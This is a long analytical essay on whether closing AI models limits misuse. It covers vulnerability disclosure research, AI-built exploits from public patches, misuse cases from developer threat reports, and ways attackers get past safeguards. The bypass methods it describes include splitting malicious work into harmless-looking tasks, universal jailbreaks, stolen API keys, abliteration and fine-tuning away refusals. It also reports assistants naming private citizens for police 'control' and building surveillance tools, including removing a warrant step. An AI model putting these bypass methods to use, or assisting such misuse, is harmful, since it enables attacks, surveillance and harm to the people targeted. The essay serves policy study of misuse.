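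Ozment and Schechter blamed Rescorla's result partly on ICAT, which often failed to list old versions that contained a flaw. Rescorla had noticed these omissions too, but he thought they made flaws look younger than they were and so exaggerated the decline. The omissions therefore do not obviously explain why he found so little decline. Ozment and Schechter's choice of OpenBSD may explain more of the difference between the two results. They reasoned that if even this system showed no improvement, less carefully maintained ones probably would not either. But OpenBSD did improve, so their study does not show whether ordinary products do.

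Later work has not settled the matter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, though today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner found no slowdown in fixes across 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another Apache product.

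In Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This hints at a problem with all this research, which is that nobody records how many hours people spend looking for flaws. A fall in reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers, and a steady rate could hide progress if more people were searching each year.

At most, these studies support a slow decline in flaws in well-maintained code. Even a slow decline is useful in OpenBSD, because at least 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed in seven and a half years. AI developers usually replace a model much sooner, which leaves less time to benefit from testing it.

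### Keeping quiet about a known flaw

If flaws barely run out, publishing one could do more harm than good. Rescorla made this argument with a short calculation. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else seems to know about. Publishing it along with a fix leads to some attacks on people who have not yet installed the fix, at a total cost of C_pub. If the researcher says nothing, there is a probability p that attackers find the flaw themselves. They then exploit it in private for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and publishes it, at which point the public attacks follow as well. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost only if

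p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

This condition is hard to meet. If private attacks would add a tenth to the damage, disclosure is worthwhile only if attackers have more than a 91% chance of finding the flaw. If their chance is 20%, private attacks must do more than four times as much damage as public ones. Rescorla added that even if attackers were sure to find the flaw eventually, most people would rather suffer the harm later than now. With harm discounted at 3% a year, private exploitation would have to increase the total harm by about 12% for disclosure to be worthwhile.

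Much depends on p, the probability that someone else will independently find the same flaw. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a cryptography mailing list that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the flaws he found. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. Ozment studied it the following year in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, and two larger studies followed in 2017.

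RAND's study examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and turned into attack tools. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, and in a typical year outsiders found and published about 5.7% of them. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

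The two figures describe different sets of flaws. Many people search popular browsers and report what they find, whereas the flaws RAND studied came from specialists looking for ones they could keep using. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if somebody published it, so its figure misses any attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Both figures are one-year rates, and the chance of rediscovery grows the longer a flaw stays unfixed.

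Direct evidence on secret attacks is harder to get. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras found some in antivirus records from 11 million computers, which logged when each file first appeared. They looked for malicious files that exploited known flaws and checked whether any had circulated before the flaw became public. Attackers had exploited 18 flaws before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure and, according to eWeek, ranged from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

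Both sides can use these results. Ten months of unnoticed attacks show that keeping a flaw secret does not stop attackers who already know about it. On the other hand, if damage is proportional to the number of attacks, C_pub is far larger than C_priv and Rescorla's condition will rarely hold. Damage is probably not proportional, though, because attackers with a secret flaw tend to choose valuable targets, as Rescorla acknowledged, and a few stolen government files may matter more than thousands of infected home computers. The study also leaves out every secret attack that antivirus companies never identified.

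The larger gap in Rescorla's calculation, which he mentions only in a footnote, is that a vendor may be able to fix a flaw without revealing it. The public attacks might then never happen, which would weaken the case against looking for flaws. He thought fixing a flaw secretly was generally impossible for open-source software but might be possible for closed products if attackers could not work out the flaw from the update. It is even easier for a company that runs the software on its own servers. So his argument for silence is strongest when users must install the fix themselves and many are slow to do so. He also left out any effect of publicity on vendors' behaviour, saying there was no good evidence of one at the time.

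### Hiding the design

It is hard to determine whether a hidden design is safer by comparing open-source products with closed ones. Richard Ford, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, explains in *Open vs. Closed* why the obvious measurements fail. The number of break-ins mostly reflects how many attackers are interested. By that standard, an old MS-DOS machine connected to the internet might look safer than a fully updated Windows XP one, because hardly anyone was still attacking MS-DOS. A count of published vulnerabilities leaves out the unpublished ones and depends on how many people are looking.

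OpenSSL shows that a low count of published flaws can be misleading. Its code had always been public, yet for about two years nobody reported a serious flaw, later named Heartbleed, that let attackers read private data from servers. After researchers announced it in 2014, the project gained money and volunteers. By the end of 2016, developers were changing the code three times as often and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Anyone judging the project by its published flaws would have thought it was getting worse just as people began to maintain it properly. The case also shows that making code public does not guarantee that anyone inspects it.

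Anderson roughly compared Windows and Linux, which each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year in the early 2000s. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so his model implied that it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Since it clearly was not, he supposed that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. That is possible, but he had no independent measurement of either, and attackers also focused more on Windows.

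Another measure, "days of risk", counts the time between the publication of a flaw and an approved fix. Ford says open-source projects tend to do badly on it because they often discuss problems in public, and the makers of the many versions of Linux cannot all have a tested patch ready on the same day. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones. Guido Schryen compared 17 open and closed products in 2011 and concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether its code was public. These results make it hard to justify a general claim for either model. Companies also do not choose at random whether to publish their code, and open and closed products differ in age, purpose, funding and popularity.

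Ford suggests asking whether a protection still works against someone who knows everything about it, which is more useful than the comparisons. Good encryption does, so its designers gain by publishing the method and letting others check it. Antivirus software often relies on rules of thumb that attackers can avoid if they know them, so some secrecy makes the attackers' job harder. Most products contain both kinds of protection. Ford would want voting software open to inspection in any case, because otherwise voters have to trust that the vendor is honest and competent.

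By this test, a filter that estimates whether a request is harmful is much closer to antivirus software than to encryption, so a developer has a reasonable case for hiding the filter's exact rules. But outsiders then can't tell a good filter from a bad one, which is Ford's worry about voting machines.

### Waiting until a fix ships

Coordinated disclosure is meant to get the benefit of publicity without giving attackers a head start. The threat of publication seems to make vendors patch faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the details became public, and found that disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

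The effect on attackers is less certain. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to get in is suspicious. They tracked attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities during nine periods of about a week each, from November 2002 to December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret at the time, some were public without a patch, and others had a patch.

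In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, while releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48. When the flaw and its patch came out together, attacks rose by 0.25, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. These numbers favour waiting for the patch, but they are fragile. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, and the entire 0.74 increase comes from three rounds of observation in January 2003. In a regression on the same data, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11, and patches were estimated to increase attacks on known flaws. The data also come from honeypots, which provide little information about attackers who choose their victims.

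*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares full disclosure of flaws with more limited forms. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, made attacks spread faster and let them reach more of the target systems. The total volume of attacks did not change, because they came earlier in the life of the flaw and died down sooner. Early attacks are worse than late ones for users who install updates promptly, but the timing makes less difference to those who never update.

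In the 2006 honeypot study, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and his co-authors inferred that attackers learn from patches, since comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. This makes the time between a patch's release and its installation dangerous. According to Anderson, most network attacks at the time already used flaws for which a patch existed.

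Open-source developers often put a fix into the public code well before they publish a warning and users receive the update. The delay can last weeks or months. For a long time, few people had the skill to turn such a fix into an attack before the update arrived.

AI has made that skill much easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a test on flaws that vendors had already patched. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. It built another eight from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to the source code. Anthropic's public models could also produce some attacks when the company switched off their safeguards. An ordinary attacker could not switch off a closed model's safeguards, which leaves the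 question of what one could achieve with an open-weight model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and four colleagues used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

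Epoch's researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited money. For each Firefox version, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, including fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

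The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early trials and a realistic offline environment for the attacks. A beginner with $1,000 could not simply have repeated it, though a criminal group could spread that cost over many attacks.

The six successes were also not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. They expect this to make similar attacks harder, so the next six versions may not be as easy to attack. But the model evidently got past Firefox's remaining protections when the flaw revealed by the fix was not enough on its own.

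None of the companies that supplied the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work or refused a request. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Stricter providers might have stopped them from renting the model, but not from running a downloaded copy.

The same approach failed against Chrome, even though the team spent around $100,000 on computing there too. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure also does not show that hidden code is safer, because most of Chrome's code is public too. The experiment did not establish why the results differed.

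Epoch advises developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and then get them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week, but the model needed less than two days. Epoch also suggests that developers avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. These steps mean more secrecy for a short time, even in projects whose code is otherwise open. Disclosure deadlines now have to cover the code of a fix as well, because publishing it gives away much of what researchers used to hold back until users were safe.

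Closed-source companies can more easily keep a fix's source code private, but Anthropic's Windows result suggests that this protects users less than it used to. Once a company sends an update to its customers, attackers can get a copy and analyse it. Software that runs only on the developer's own servers avoids this problem.

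## Which misusers a closed system stops

A closed service puts several barriers between a misuser and a harmful answer. Getting past them takes time, money or skill, and involves some risk of exposure. A barrier that makes a bored teenager give up may hardly slow a criminal group.

### What each barrier costs

The first barrier is sign-up, which takes an ordinary user a few minutes and so turns away few casual misusers, but it connects their later requests to a name. Determined attackers break that connection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes people who hid behind VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from), foreign phone numbers and frequently changed accounts. One Iranian operator developed malware through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations.

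Refusals stop people who ask openly and don't try again. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian operator's openly malicious requests, but was more likely to help when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. In another case, it refused to write a report for a user linked to Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for officials to "control". A refusal like that delays a persistent user by little more than the time it takes to rephrase the request.

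Filters can be much harder to get past, at least on the subjects they were designed for. Anthropic found a researcher outside the US using Claude for work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent several weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of the weakest, which Anthropic says gave mainly clerical help. The filters did not stop the project, but they limited how much Claude helped it. Filters interfered little with two other researchers, who worked on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the filter for that subject to keep novices away from known weapons, and it did not cover new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

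Providers monitor for patterns across requests. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. No single request looked unusual, but together they showed an attempt to get around European trade controls. Monitoring is probably better suited to catching determined attackers than casual misusers, since somebody who asks a single bad question leaves no pattern. To avoid detection, an attacker has to spread the work over several accounts or find a way to use the model that leaves no record. Some business services let customers use a model without the provider keeping their conversations. A platform for virologists in countries that Anthropic does not serve used such a service to hide its users' questions.

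How much a ban hinders a misuser depends on how hard the account is to replace. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a figure of 1.45 million bans for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025. Someone with one phone number and one bank card may lose access permanently. But the virologists' platform regained access within days, and within weeks its developers were working from consumer subscriptions under new identities.

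Developers can also report users to the police, which could deter a casual misuser in a country where the police would act on the report. It does little to deter a state espionage group, or the consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, because both work for governments.

### Blocking and deterrence

A filter blocks a request whether or not the user fears being caught. Deterrence stops people who could probably get an answer but do not try, because they expect the developer to identify them and somebody to punish them. A closed service's accounts and logs make it possible to identify and punish misusers.

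Some users evidently feel no such fear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers in Cambodian scam operations who told ChatGPT what they did for a living, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. Others took care to hide. The bird flu researcher signed up through a privacy-focused email provider, and one of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. But both carried on with the work, so they were cautious but not deterred. Many users also needed a VPN simply because Anthropic does not serve their countries.

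People who held back for fear of exposure would never appear in a developer's records, or would appear only as customers who asked for nothing harmful. Deterrence could therefore be common even if no developer could measure it.

### Stopping most attackers but little of the harm

How much harm the barriers prevent depends on which misusers they stop. Suppose 1,000 casual misusers would each do 1 unit of harm, and 10 determined attackers would each do 1,000. The attackers would then do 10,000 of the 11,000 total units.

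Suppose 1,000 casual misusers would each do one unit of harm, and 10 determined attackers would each do 1,000 units. If closure stops 90% of the casual misusers and 10% of the determined attackers, it stops 900 casual misusers and one determined attacker. The total number of misusers falls by 89%, from 1,010 to 109, but the harm falls by only 17%, from 11,000 units to 9,100. Stopping one more determined attacker would prevent ten times as much harm as stopping the remaining 100 casual misusers.

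The share of harm prevented is an average of the two stopping rates, weighted by how much harm each group would do. If casual misusers would do a share *w* of the harm, closure prevents

0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*.

In the example, *w* is 1/11. Closure would prevent half the harm only if casual misusers caused half of it, which would take 10,000 of them instead of 1,000. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others the same.

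| Assumption | Attackers stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 89% | 17% |
| Each determined attacker would do only 10 units of harm | 89% | 83% |
| Closure stops half of the determined attackers | 90% | 54% |
| The nine determined attackers who get through do 30% less harm | 89% | 42% |
| With unrestricted help, 50 of the casual misusers would do 1,000 units each | 89% | 77% |
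| Half of the casual misusers who were stopped, and the one determined attacker, do the same harm with another system | 45% | 4% |

The bird flu case resembles the fourth row, since the researcher got past the barrier but had to use weaker models. A barrier can therefore be worth having even if it stops almost no determined attackers outright.

The fifth row is the best case for closure. A capable model could turn people with little skill into dangerous attackers, and the safeguards might stop most of them. The 77% figure depends on these 50 people giving up as easily as other casual misusers. If they are as persistent as the determined attackers, and closure stops 10% of them, it prevents only 11% of the harm.

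Anthropic has found at least one person of this kind. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and breached at least 14. Anthropic says AI is turning such "low-level" hackers into serious threats. This one also had the patience to run the campaign for a month on other people's accounts. Skill and persistence used to go together more often, because acquiring the skill took persistence. A model can supply much of the skill, so the barriers mainly stop people who lack persistence.

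### How long safeguards hold against experts

The stopping rates in the example are guesses, but tests give some idea of how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and try to bypass the safeguards, often in partnership with the developers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for models released up to October 2025.

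The testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. On this evidence, a skilled and patient attacker could get past the safeguards of any closed model.

An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, using an already public weakness. With another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

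Seven hours of expert work will put off nearly every casual misuser, but a criminal group that can find such an expert would pay only one day's wages. If people share a jailbreak, the cost per attacker is even lower, though the developer can also discover and patch it more easily. A real attacker may also lose accounts, which the count of expert hours does not include.

The fortyfold difference comes from only two models, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. The testers often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other topics, sometimes without any jailbreak. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find also worked on some very recent systems. The testers got past the safeguards of the least protected closed models about as quickly as those of open-weight models.

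More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work developers put into them. In its view, even strong safeguards only delay misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, but society can use the delay to prepare.

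In a more recent case, according to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract hacking ability from Claude Fable. Z.ai is the well-funded company whose GLM 5.3 model Epoch used to attack Firefox. Fable had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse than earlier Claude models, and they spoiled the results until Z.ai gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. The only evidence for this is Anthropic's account, and Z.ai is its competitor. If the account is accurate, Fable's safeguards stopped Z.ai, but Z.ai got what it wanted from other models, including one of Anthropic's.

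### Stolen and resold accounts

Many determined attackers steal access instead of signing up. Businesses that build on a closed model identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that their software sends in place of a password. Companies sometimes leave these keys in public code, mobile apps or websites, and thieves run automated searches for them. Anthropic says that in the cases it describes, the keys came from customers' systems and the thieves never broke into Anthropic's own.

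A stolen key lets an attacker use the model at the owner's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the fraudulent bills from such attacks at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A stolen key also hides the attacker, because the service attributes the requests to the key's owner. The French-speaking hacktivist rotated among stolen keys so that malicious requests blended in with the owners' own. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

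Resellers offer the same access to people who could not steal it themselves. Anthropic investigated an account and found that it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them drafted a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox in about an hour. Because a reseller creates the accounts and replaces banned ones, its customers need much less determination to get access, so closure stops a smaller share of casual misusers.

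Buying from criminals has its own risks, however. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, passed its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their credentials. Fraud like this probably deters some buyers, but developers can't count it as one of their safeguards.

The largest networks of fraudulent accounts belong to companies. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, of using thousands of these accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Bans do little to stop an organisation that can prepare thousands of replacement accounts.

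A stolen account gives access only to the models its owner could use. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and took keys from at least one. Its stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and Anthropic says they all failed. Withholding the model worked against this group, although bans and account checks had not.

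### Who the developers caught

Most of the public evidence on misuse of closed models comes from developers' reports on the misusers they find. The most serious cases involve state-linked espionage. Anthropic banned a group it associates with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators had used Claude throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Whenever security software recognised their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection again. Anthropic's safeguards evidently did not prevent most of this, and the bans came after the thefts.

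The ShinyHunters affiliates also did a lot of damage before Anthropic banned them. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company.

Influence campaigns used AI heavily but often achieved little. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted hardly any readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that built a fake think tank and also appears to have had a small audience.

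Better access to AI might not have helped these campaigns much. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America that relied largely on human researchers, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. When a campaign is limited by its followers or staff, blocking its access to a chatbot prevents less harm than the volume of text suggests.

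In one scam, a Chinese app studio used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 invented characters to talk to at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so little in it would trigger a refusal.

Google's reports also describe attackers moving from using AI for assistance to using it in active attacks. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) noted that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. By May 2026, the group described "industrial-scale" use. Google also found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this. These reports cover other companies' tools as well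 as Google's Gemini, so their findings do not all reflect on Gemini's safeguards.

Developers find misusers in several ways. Anthropic found the virologists' platform after a filter blocked a grant application whose subject worried the company enough to investigate further. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries, tipped Anthropic off about a propagandist in the Central African Republic who was producing scripts for a local radio station. Anthropic also uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations to help investigators look for patterns. A closed service makes all this possible. When OpenAI's user in Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports, OpenAI learned about operations that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, most of which had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

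### What misusers keep after a ban

A ban ends a user's access to the model but does not undo the work it has already done for them. The consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and to remove a step that required a warrant. The finished system runs on local computers with a different model, so the surveillance could continue even though the ban stopped the consultant from developing it further with Claude.

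A weapons group in northern Yemen is a less clear-cut case. It used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic then banned the accounts, which may have slowed the group's efforts to fix the rocket, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

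Most of the hackers Anthropic catches are building malware, which they can keep after a ban. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which requires continuing access to the model. A ban therefore hurts those 54 sooner than it hurts someone who already has a working program. The 54 also scored well above average on Anthropic's measure of risk, so bans may be most effective against some of the most dangerous users.

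Some misusers come back after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probable Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators that other companies seem to have made. Like the virologists' platform, this is a single case, and the reports do not give the share of banned users who return. A developer would struggle to measure that share, because the returning users who disguise themselves best look like new customers.

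### How far to trust the reports

Threat reports cover only the misuse that developers detect and choose to describe. Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the accounts had enough detail to classify the techniques. Cases selected in these ways can't show what proportion of misusers the safeguards stop.

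Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among the 832 accounts, the share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score includes Claude's assessment of each user's skill, which they found was only weakly related to the rest of the score. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more, but it might also mean that the score measures skill poorly.

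The developer usually sees only part of an operation. OpenAI estimated that one Cambodian scam defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the figures came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify them, and scammers may exaggerate to impress a supervisor. Anthropic cannot see an influence campaign once it goes live, so it has to rely on public sources to judge the campaign's effect.

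The companies also have an interest in the conclusions. Reports of disrupted plots make a closed service look vigilant, and Anthropic uses its biological cases to argue for checking users' identities and keeping records of their queries. That may be sound advice, but it favours the kind of service Anthropic sells. The reports are more credible than a list of successes would be because they include embarrassing details, such as the surveillance tools that Claude built for Iranian security units without objection.

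Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of how attackers used hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware, the same method Anthropic attributes to the Russian espionage group. The FBI and an impersonated law firm warned the public about a scam that OpenAI had also found, in which criminals posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. These sources support the claim that the operations existed, but they do not show how much AI contributed or whether the bans reduced the harm.

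### Whether misusers give up

To measure deterrence, researchers would need to follow the same misusers across several services before and after one service tightened its safeguards. This is very difficult because each developer sees only its own users. Broader statistics are also weak. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remains limited.

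Criminal forums offer some indirect evidence. Security Affairs' *Google* draws on Google's research and reports strong demand there for AI tools built for crime. Most criminals cannot build their own models, so they rely on established services. One product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private AI for malware and phishing but actually combined commercial and open-source tools. If closed services deterred most criminals, sellers would have less reason to build on them. But the demand for special criminal tools suggests that safeguards or the fear of exposure do bother some customers. Google sells one of these services, so the evidence is not fully independent.

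Individual cases show users switching to other models more clearly than they show users giving up. After the virologists' platform regained access, its developers rebuilt it to send biology questions to more permissive models, and tested that Claude would not receive the ones it normally refused. In October 2025, the user in Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on how the campaign was going. The wider operation also had access to Chinese open-weight models, so one American company's refusal did little to hinder it.

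The campaign against Takaichi had almost no audience. OpenAI found videos with fewer than ten views and posts with no responses, and the user reported that social media platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The refusal may have weakened the campaign, but the removal of the accounts is a more obvious reason for its failure.

The best evidence for closure is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. Perhaps attackers tried them and gave up, as Z.ai did with Fable. But Fable was new, so attackers had had less time to work on it, and some of the Mythos models were never open to the public. Some attackers may also have got through unnoticed. The Russian spies, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist were all able to misuse Anthropic's less protected models.

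## How determined attackers get the same capability elsewhere

A refusal does little to hinder an attacker if another model will do the job almost as well, as in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes accounting for such alternatives by assessing an open-weight model's marginal risk, defined as the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search.

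Their framework has six steps. A researcher describes the threat, works out how much of that harm already happens, and assesses how well existing defences limit it. The researcher then provides evidence that the model makes the harm worse, judges how easily people could defend themselves against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. For example, a study that shows only that a chatbot can explain a dangerous procedure does not show whether a search engine would have served just as well.

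The value of closure is the harm attackers would do with a model's weights minus the harm they do without them. If attackers would do 100 units of harm a month with the weights and 60 with the best alternative, closure prevents 40 units a month. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out after five months, closure has prevented 200 units, and it prevents nothing more unless defenders used that time to reduce later harm. If their repairs cut the later harm from 100 units a month to 90, closure would prevent another 200 units over the following 20 months.

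The value of keeping an AI system closed depends on how good the alternatives are, how soon they improve and what defenders do in the meantime. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically as one example of low marginal risk. They expected such judgements to change as models improved, and models have since improved most alarmingly in this area.

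### Downloading a model and removing its refusals

Most attackers would find it easiest to download an open-weight model. The largest ones need more than a home computer. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A criminal group can rent servers with that much memory or pay a hosting company to run the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosting companies know which models their customers use and could help developers monitor that use, so a cautious attacker has a reason to run a private copy.

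The model may still refuse some requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused hacking tasks, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually needed only a few more attempts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Someone who wants to remove the refusals permanently can fine-tune the model or use a technique called abliteration. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described the idea behind it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They gave a model harmful and harmless requests, recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers, and subtracted the average for one set of requests from the average for the other. The difference gave a direction associated with refusing. They then altered the weights to stop the model producing activity in that direction, and it mostly stopped refusing. This worked on 13 open-weight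 models with up to 72 billion weights.

Many attackers won't need to go that far. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, and publicly known jailbreaks did not help much. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws, without any malicious framing, it never refused.

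Some closed services also allow fine-tuning, which can damage their safeguards in the same way. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But the developer of a closed model can check customers' fine-tuning data and can withdraw the service.

For many crimes, an attacker does not need the best model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. Criminals break into networks, keep their access, move money and sell tools to one another, and an AI agent they run privately could help with all of it. If he is right, GLM-5.2 already gives these groups most of what they want, and keeping a stronger model closed prevents only the additional harm they would do with it. The same is true of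 scams like the one on dating apps, because ordinary role-play does not require a leading model.

### Copying ability from a closed model's answers

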